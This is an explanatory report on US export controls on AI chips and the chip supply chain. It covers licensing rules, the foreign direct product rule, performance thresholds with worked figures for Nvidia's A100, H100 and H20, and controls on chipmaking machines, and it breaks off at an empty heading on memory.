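# Export controls on AI chips and their supply chain

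## How export controls reach the AI supply chain

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or know-how to particular countries or companies, or for particular uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the processors that train and run AI models and to the machines that make those processors, with China as the main target. Japan and the Netherlands, which also have chip-equipment industries, have adopted some similar controls, and China has put export controls on some materials that chipmakers need.

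An AI chip here means a processor built for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. The controls depend on the fact that very few companies can make one, and most of those companies are in the United States or allied countries.

### The companies behind one chip

The supply chain for AI chips begins with design, which is led by Nvidia. Its closest American rival is AMD, and both companies are Californian. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after an affair raised national security concerns, and Colette Kress took over in the interim, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Huang resigns amid spy affair row* (2026). Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to an investment firm's estimate cited in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, published soon after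 the October 2022 rules. CSIS attributed much of this share to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Customers who leave CUDA have to solve many hard programming problems for which it already provides free solutions.

Modern chips hold tens of billions of transistors, which engineers lay out with electronic design automation software. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics lead the market for this software. All three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, although the German company Siemens owns Mentor.

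The finished design goes to a factory whose machines only a handful of suppliers can build. ASML, a Dutch company, is by far the largest maker of lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan, supply much of the rest, according to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, an EA Forum post from early 2025. CSIS noted that after a sale, American suppliers often keep staff at the customer's factory to advise, troubleshoot and repair, so a government can hurt a factory that already owns the machines by forbidding this service.

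Nvidia and AMD do not own chip factories. They hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and for the most advanced chips that foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) put TSMC at 75 percent of the pure-play foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier. Samsung of South Korea had 6 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5 percent. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to reach 44 percent in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies manufacturing chips of their own design.

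An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States; CXMT is their Chinese challenger. TSMC also dominates the next step, packaging the processor and memory together, with a process it calls CoWoS. Zeng reported that TSMC had raised its monthly CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers, but Counterpoint Research found that AI demand for advanced chips and advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter.

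After packaging, the chain spreads across more companies. Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro in the United States are among those that build the chips into servers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a growing number of smaller operators install the servers in data centres, and AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba own or rent the computing power. No single company or country controls these later steps to the extent that TSMC controls manufacturing. Exporters also lose track of the goods at this stage, because a server can change hands several times and, once it is running, a customer on another continent can use it over a network.

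The October 2022 rules restricted four points of this chain at once, and CSIS explained why one would not have been enough. If Washington had only stopped Nvidia's sales to China, that money would have gone to Chinese chip designers, who had lacked the customers to catch up. So the rules also restricted design software and closed foreign foundries to Chinese designers of high-end chips. Those designers could then have turned to factories in China, so the rules restricted chipmaking machines. China might then have built its own machines, so the rules covered their components too.

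### What decides whether a sale needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on AI chips and their supply chain. The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress gave BIS its powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and can tighten or loosen the controls by statute. The Act allows BIS to make a rule final before the public has commented on it. The rule published on 19 November 2026 took effect that day, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

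Much of the industry's response to such rules comes through trade associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents American chip companies, SEMI represents the makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents technology companies more broadly. They may have less of a hearing than they did. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, described a Commerce Department that was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Nor is BIS always the real author. Its own press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US federal documents have used for artificial intelligence since September 2026.)

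An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. The same applies to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country.

Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Chips are classified by performance thresholds, including one for total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of a chip's speed. Asked how BIS defined artificial intelligence for the first rules, Kendler (2022) replied in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that BIS did not need a definition because the controls rest on the chip's technical parameters.

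Whether a chip needs an export licence depends partly on its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An advanced AI chip needs a licence for D:5 and for most countries in two other groups that raise security or missile-technology concerns. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the text of the November rule, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to buyers or places the original export did not permit. This addition does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the seller reports the transaction.

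Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever in the world the company takes delivery. This requirement dates from November 2023. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026 because it had caused confusion, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reported. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. Its best-known entry is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that also designs the Ascend AI chips. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the extension as part of a truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10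 January 2027.

Some uses require a licence even when the destination and the buyer do not. The 2022 rules covered supercomputers and advanced chip production in China. The November 2026 rule added data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Until then, a Chinese company could rent abroad a chip that it could not buy, because BIS did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an activity the EAR covered. BIS had reached that conclusion in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

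The data-centre control and several others depend on the seller's "knowledge". A seller is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of the forbidden use or buyer, but may not be if the buyer skilfully deceived it.

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a controlled transaction, and how freely BIS grants licences matters as much as whether the law requires them. In 2022 BIS announced a presumption of denial for most applications, with case-by-case review for the facilities of US and allied companies. For AI chips bound for China, CSIS described the result as "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban." BIS can reverse such a policy without changing the list of controlled items, as it did on 15 January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case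 review. Exporters still needed a licence to send these chips to China, but they now had a prospect of getting one.

### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so export controls would have little effect if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. Two rules extend the EAR to foreign-made goods, and companies often confuse them.

Under the de minimis rule, a whole foreign product comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters, gives the threshold as 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count. For example, a Japanese instrument worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of parts needing a licence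 for China is below the threshold for China, at 20 percent. If the same parts would also need a licence for Iran, the instrument exceeds the threshold for Iran.

BIS has removed the de minimis threshold for some goods. Since December 2024, it has not applied to certain chipmaking equipment bound for China that contains a US-origin chip. The new data-centre control has no threshold either, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so US-origin chips remain subject to it even when built into a foreign server.

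The foreign direct product rule concerns production, and a product with no American parts at all can fall under it. The version for advanced chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covers a foreign-made chip or computer in the controlled categories if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR.
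- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, or from a plant with a "major component" of that kind. Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, including equipment for testing.

A Dutch or Japanese machine also counts if its maker built it from the specified US technology. CSIS judged in 2022 that every advanced chip factory in the world depended critically on US technology. If so, the second condition covers practically every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it. The destination hardly limits this coverage, because BIS extended the rule to the whole world in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. BIS kept the worldwide scope when it formally rescinded the rest of the scheme in November 2026.

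If a chip comes under the EAR, whether its sale needs a licence depends on the four facts above, even when the sale is between, say, a Taiwanese company and a Malaysian one.

Separate versions of the rule apply to companies that BIS marks with footnotes on the Entity List. Footnote 1 covers mainly Huawei and its affiliates, and footnote 4 covers Chinese organisations in supercomputing and advanced chips, 28 of them when BIS introduced it in October 2022. Whatever its classification, even an ordinary component can need a licence for sale to these buyers if its production line depends on American technology. Hamamoto cites, for example, a $300 million settlement over hard disk drives. The 2020 version aimed at Huawei cut its chip-design arm, HiSilicon, off from the foundries it relied on and, according to CSIS, forced it out of the market for several years. Foreign foundries have a strong reason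 to comply, because they risk losing their supply of American machines if they serve a forbidden customer.

### A chip from California, Taiwan and Singapore

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip with American software, TSMC manufactures and packages it in Taiwan, and a distributor in Singapore sells it. The chip never enters the United States. It contains no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not bring it under US control. The foreign direct product rule does, on two separate grounds, because the chip is the product of US design technology and is made on machines that embody US technology. Its performance puts it in 3A090. Whether the distributor needs a licence then depends on the customer.

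| Customer in Singapore | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company serving local businesses | No, if the seller reports the sale | US headquarters |
| Singaporean cloud company serving local businesses | Yes | Destination |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, as since November 2023 | Location of the parent |
| US cloud company renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Use |
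| Trader who will ship the chips on to Shanghai | Yes | Final destination |

A month earlier the Singaporean cloud company could have bought the chips without a licence, because BIS then enforced the requirement only for the older country groups and for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The rental threshold of 12 million TPP equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, far fewer than a large modern data centre holds. The threshold also applies after the sale, so if the US cloud company starts with local customers and later signs a Chinese developer above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use.

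All five answers depend on how accurate and complete the distributor's information is. The trader sending chips to Shanghai will not disclose the destination, and on paper may look exactly like the Singaporean cloud company. This is presumably why the November rule requires a licence for both, and why it requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

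### The security case and China's objection

The US government's stated reasons for the controls are mainly military. Kendler told companies in 2022 that AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and that militaries could use it for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. Disinformation and surveillance that violates human rights were also concerns. The November 2026 rule lists more dangers: more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption and the theft of algorithms.

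That explains a control on the Chinese military, but not obviously one on every company in China. The United States justifies the broader control by pointing to what it calls "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing the barriers between civilian and military research. It had tried a narrower control in 2015, when it blocked Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university went on building world-leading supercomputers with the banned chips, which it obtained through shell companies, according to CSIS. One case does not prove that every targeted control would fail, but it illustrates how easily a civilian buyer can stand in for a military one.

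Kendler gave another aim that is harder to call defensive. She said the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in foundational technologies such as advanced chips and would seek "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS, which was broadly sympathetic to the controls, interpreted the chipmaking measures as an attempt to push China's technology below the level it had already reached.

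China's government argues that Washington stretches the idea of national security to justify controls that are really meant to contain China's development. The EA Forum post quotes the foreign minister, Wang Yi, calling the controls "a bewildering level of unfathomable absurdity", and reports that Xi Jinping has compared their importance to that of the American stance on Taiwanese independence.

The objection has some force, since keeping the largest possible lead in a general-purpose technology holds back the other country's economy, whatever the motive. It fits less well with the rules' exemptions, which a government seeking general economic containment would have had little reason to make. The 2022 controls deliberately left out older kinds of chip, which make up most of China's production, and the November 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media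 companies, which are a large commercial use of AI.

China's Ministry of Commerce, which runs the country's export controls, has responded by restricting exports of materials such as gallium and germanium. It has suspended its near-ban on selling them to the United States until 27 January 2027, seventeen days after the American suspension of the Entity List extension ends, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026). The United States has kept its core chip controls in force through the truce, but its willingness to trade away the extension, which it had also justified on security grounds, makes China's suspicion easier to understand.

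## Performance limits on AI chips and the chips redesigned to meet them

US controls on AI chips depend on a few numerical limits in the list entry 3A090. A data-centre chip above these limits needs BIS's permission to go to China, while under the 2022 and 2023 rules a chip just below them generally needed none. Nvidia has twice designed chips for the Chinese market to meet these limits: the A800 and H800 after the October 2022 rule, and the H20 after the October 2023 rule.

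### The 2022 test and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the entry. It covered a chip only if the chip met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to memory.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

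Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must keep passing results to one another. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS assumed that AI capability came from fast processors and the ability to connect many of them. The thresholds closely matched Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, which has a connection speed of exactly 600 GB/s and a processing score of 4,992.

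The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by redesigning its chips to fail just one. In November 2022, within weeks of the rule taking effect, it announced the A800, an A100 with its connection cut to 400 GB/s and the same processing speed. Nvidia made the same change to the newer H100, whose connection runs at 900 GB/s, to produce the H800. The H800's connection is well under the limit, at 300 GB/s according to CSIS or 400 GB/s according to engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that trained its V3 model on H800s.

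CSIS blames the rule's failure partly on manufacturers' freedom to understate a chip's connection speed, or to sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could raise later. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the rule, which covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s. Nvidia also said at the launch that customers could not program the A800 past the limit. A simpler explanation is that reducing the connection speed did little to make the chips less useful. Engineers can divide the work so that chips exchange less data, or have them exchange it while they are still calculating. A slower connection makes training take somewhat longer, but it does not slow the processor itself.

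BIS came to much the same view, writing a year later that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed and introduced total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

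MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Data sheets usually count each one as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, so an exporter can multiply the data sheet's speed by the bit length to get TPP. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If different number formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises faster rates for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but these do not count towards TPP.

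Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the area covers logic dies with non-planar transistors, which manufacturers typically use at 16 nanometres and below. It includes caches, the small memories on the processor itself, but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

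The 2023 rule used these measures to set two bands for data-centre chips:

| Band | A chip falls in it if | What a sale to China required under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day wait, after which the sale could go ahead if BIS had not objected |

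Chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Those with a higher TPP qualified for the same notification procedure as the lower band. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it needed BIS's clearance for export to China. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores.

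### Why BIS added density

BIS worried that Chinese companies would buy large numbers of smaller chips which, "if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips". It could have dealt with this by lowering the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 for every chip. CSET thought officials probably wanted a 1,600 limit but saw that, on its own, it would also cover discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates old chips from new ones because newer designs and factories fit more processing into each square millimetre. The newer chips also usually use less energy for the same work.

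Two Nvidia chips with nearly the same TPP illustrate the difference. The V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimetres. Its density is about 2.5, so it falls outside both bands. The L4, from 2023, has a slightly lower TPP of about 1,940, but its die is only 294 square millimetres. Its density is therefore 6.6, which puts it in the upper band with the H100.

An administration official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* described density as a defence against "chiplet workarounds", in which a company strings several small chips together. The rules already covered part of this. According to CSET, exporters have had to add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board since 2022, so splitting one large processor into several small ones on the same board does not avoid the limit.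 Density matters more for small chips that a customer buys on separate boards and connects in a data centre.

Officials also told reporters that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, but BIS did not need that threshold to control them. Both chips have a TPP above 4,800, so they came under control once BIS removed the connection test.

### Worked figures for the A100, H100 and H20

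Published specifications give the chips' peak speeds for dense 16-bit calculations and the areas of their dies. In each line below, the first calculation gives TPP and the second gives density:

- **A100:** 312 × 16 = 4,992; 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0
- **H100:** 989 × 16 = 15,824; 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4
- **H20:** 148 × 16 = 2,368; 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the lower band's threshold of 2,400, a margin of 1.3 percent. The lower band also covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The H20 avoids this second condition because its die is large. It uses the same die as the H100 with much of the processing capacity disabled, and the legal definition of density includes the whole area of the die. If Nvidia had built a new chip with the same TPP on less than 740 square millimetres, its density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would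 have fallen in the lower band.

| Chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Above the 2022 limits? | In a 2023 band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 600 | 2,000 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Upper |
| A800 (80 GB) | 400 | 2,000 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Upper |
| H100 | 900 | 3,350 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Upper |
| H20 | 900 | 4,000 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | Neither |

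The H20 connects to other chips as fast as the H100 does. Nvidia had cut that speed for the A800 and H800, but had no reason to cut it again once BIS stopped measuring it. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test measured memory speed.

### Why fast memory makes up for a slow processor

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so a developer would need six to seven H20s to match the raw processing of one H100. This is a severe handicap for training a large model, but less of one for running a finished model.

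A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory, and it then does only about two operations with each one. Suppose a model serves a single user and has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and less than half a millisecond to do the calculations, so its processor is idle most of the time. The H100 calculates nearly seven times as fast but takes about 21 milliseconds to fetch the same parameters. At best, the H20 produces 57 tokens per second and the H100 produces 48.

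This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can fetch the parameters once for all of them but must do separate calculations for each. In this simplified example, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at nearly 300, so a busy service can get far more output from an H100. The H20 also does worse at processing long prompts, because a model can work on all of a prompt's tokens together, which keeps the processor busy.

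Reasoning models moved the balance back towards memory. These models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, often thousands of tokens. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each token. It also has to read a separate record of each user's text so far, so memory traffic grows as the text gets longer. Training now involves more of this work too, because developers improve reasoning models by having them generate many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones.

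Nvidia designed the H20 before any of this was public, so it could not have known exactly how useful the chip would become, but the importance of memory was already well known. CSIS describes a "memory wall", the gap between how fast processors can work and how fast memory can supply them with data, and lists the 2023 rule's neglect of memory speed as one of its technical gaps. BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself in December 2024, but the H20, which contains that memory, remained on sale.

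### What the companies and their associations said

In late August 2022, before the restrictions became public, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China. AMD received a similar requirement for its MI250. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of expected sales in that quarter were at risk, while AMD said it did not expect a material effect. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about a fifth of revenue at both companies that year, although those totals included chips for personal computers and games.

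After the 2023 rule, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was so strong elsewhere. In November 2023 it said that China and the other affected destinations had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. It expected those sales to fall sharply and growth in other regions to more than make up for the decline. AMD tried to design a chip for the Chinese market, but Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that US officials had judged it too powerful to sell without a licence.

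SIA, the American chip companies' association, was more critical. In October 2023 it said it was still evaluating the rule but warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm American chip companies without making the country safer, and could push foreign customers to other suppliers. It urged the government to coordinate with allies. Export Compliance Daily also quoted Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who argued that companies would lose their most profitable sales and therefore the money to research the next generation of chips.

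Nvidia's forecast is evidence against Atkinson's argument in the short run, since a company that can sell every chip it makes elsewhere loses little by giving up one market. The forecast does not settle SIA's concern about customers turning to other suppliers, because the effect would take years to appear in an American company's accounts.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The October 2023 thresholds for both bands appear to still be in force. BIS's January 2026 chip rule changed how the agency reviews licence applications but did not change the 3A090 entry. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change to the chip thresholds.

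BIS has since added other limits for other purposes. The January rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, an H100 with faster memory, meets both conditions. The November rule's limit of 12 million TPP applies to data centres, not single chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the published thresholds, but in April 2025 BIS wrote to the company to require a licence for the chip, without changing the thresholds.

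### Are numerical thresholds worth keeping?

The first argument for numerical limits is that they give exporters certainty. An exporter can classify a chip from its data sheet without asking BIS, and the same test applies to American chips, Chinese chips and chips not yet designed. Even with numerical limits, BIS expected its 2022 controls on listed items to bring in 1,600 more licence applications a year. A vaguer test, such as whether a chip is "useful for training advanced AI", would presumably have produced many more applications and led cautious companies to refuse sales the government did not want to stop.

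The 2022 rule did not provide this certainty at first. BIS received 43 relevant public comments on it. One commenter said the rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate business to be safe. BIS rejected the claim about specialists but agreed that its notes had allowed more than one way to calculate processing speed, so it replaced the original measure with TPP and defined the calculation in detail.

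A clear performance threshold is also of limited use if foundries cannot check whether a chip exceeds it. CSET reported in 2023 that foundries had no technology to screen customers' design files for TPP or density and relied mainly on what customers told them. BIS therefore gave them a cruder warning sign, requiring them to investigate further if a chip will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the upper band unless there is evidence otherwise.

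The main objection to a published limit is that chip designers can aim for it. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She had also promised to update the rules at least once a year. But the A800 was on the market for about a year before BIS restricted it, and the H20 for longer.

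How much a redesign weakens a chip depends on what the designer has to cut. To sell the A800, Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed by a third, and its Chinese customers could still train large models on it. To sell the H20, it cut the H100's processing speed by 85 percent. The 2023 thresholds therefore did limit processing speed, but they did not limit the use of chips to run models, because they did not cover memory.

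The 2022 conditions were joined by "and", so Nvidia could avoid the controls by failing whichever condition was easier to fail. The 2023 conditions were joined by "or", which made redesign harder because a chip had to stay outside all of them. BIS also hoped that the lower band would let it examine what officials called "gray-zone" chips before they shipped. But any such band has a lower limit, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below it.

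BIS could rely instead on letters to individual companies, as it did with the H20. A letter can take effect at once and can name a particular chip, which makes it harder for a designer to work around. But other companies may not know what the letter contains, and a company that has spent a year on a legal product can suddenly lose its market. That is a drawback for a government that wants companies to plan around its rules. Letters seem better suited to correcting a threshold that has failed than to replacing thresholds altogether.

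The January 2026 rule combines numerical performance limits with conditions that make redesign much less attractive. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. A chip made only for China could not meet the first two conditions, however low its TPP. The rule's performance limits are still much looser than those of its predecessors, making chips with more than six times the H20's TPP eligible for review for export to China.

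## Controls on chipmaking machines, memory and contract manufacturing

The United States has also restricted chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and orders to foreign foundries, because limiting Nvidia's chip sales to China achieves little if Chinese designers can have similar chips made. It depends on foreign companies, chiefly ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, to make these restrictions work.

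### How a factory prints a chip

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeating three operations dozens of times. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive layer above the film. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed.

The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Engineers measure fineness by half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next:

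smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so their theoretical limit is about 36 nanometres. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10. ASML rates the two types at 38 and 13 nanometres in practice. (Names such as "7 nanometre" are labels for generations of chips and no longer match any measurement on them.)

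Only ASML sells EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML took about two decades to make the machine reliable, with money from its largest customers, mirrors from the German company Zeiss and a light source from Cymer, a Californian company that it bought in 2013. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market.

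A factory without EUV can still use multipatterning to print finer lines than one DUV exposure allows. One method splits a dense pattern across several exposures. Another prints a line, deposits film along both sides and etches away the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Both methods add steps, and any step can misalign or damage a layer. If each extra step ruins 1 percent of the chips, 30 extra steps leave 74 percent of the chips that would otherwise have worked. If each step ruins 2 percent, 55 percent are left.

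The Chinese foundry SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made with DUV machines by July 2022, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. SMIC had expected to produce hundreds of thousands of such wafers a month, but in December 2024 its output was still in the low tens of thousands. DUV machines let China make advanced chips, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers.

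### The limits of 2019 to 2023

The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese manufacturers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026 alone, and probably have more than 300 in use, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

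In October 2022 the United States set limits by chip generation. A supplier needed a licence for almost anything subject to US rules if it knew that the goods would go to a factory in China making any of these:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more

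American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such factories, so American engineers stopped servicing machines there.

These US limits did not bind ASML or Tokyo Electron in the same way, and the United States spent the following months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to act. Since July 2023 Japan has required permission to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required it for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. In September 2024 the Dutch also took over the licensing of two older models, which the United States had restricted a year earlier, and in 2025 they extended their controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

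The Japanese and Dutch controls left two gaps. They covered only listed machines, while the United States also controlled what a factory did with unlisted ones. They also still let Japanese and Dutch companies service machines in China, including models those companies could no longer sell there.

### The December 2024 rule

BIS requires a licence to export chipmaking machines that are useful only for advanced chips to any buyer in China. For machines that also make older chips, it requires one only for certain customers and uses, which makes deception possible. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by CSIS, argued that SMIC bought machines "for 28nm" and used them for 7-nanometre chips. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had bought American equipment through shell companies.

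BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software. Many of the additions were etching, deposition and related machines that make multipatterning easier. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. It gave exporters eight new warning signs to check for, such as an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips.

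The rule also extended US control over foreign-made machines through two new foreign direct product rules. Under these, a foreign machine can fall under US control if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. One covers advanced machines bound for China. The other covers a much longer list of machines, but only for companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. There were 16 such companies at first, including SMIC affiliates, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). CSIS thought the one-chip test could conceivably cover every chipmaking machine in the world.

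BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from much of this. A Japanese company could ship from Japan under Japanese rules, but its shipments from a plant in Malaysia were still subject to the US controls. American companies could not avoid the controls by shipping from such plants either. According to CSIS, they had expanded production abroad partly to keep supplying China. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the exempt list. CSIS was most concerned about South Korea, whose deposition machines could replace American ones.

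Chinese chipmakers had plenty of time to prepare for later controls. CSIS reported that they built up a huge stock of equipment between October 2022 and December 2024, and it called delay one of the greatest weaknesses of the American approach. A factory that already has a machine needs only parts and maintenance to keep it running, so later controls on machine sales affect it less.

### Memory for AI chips

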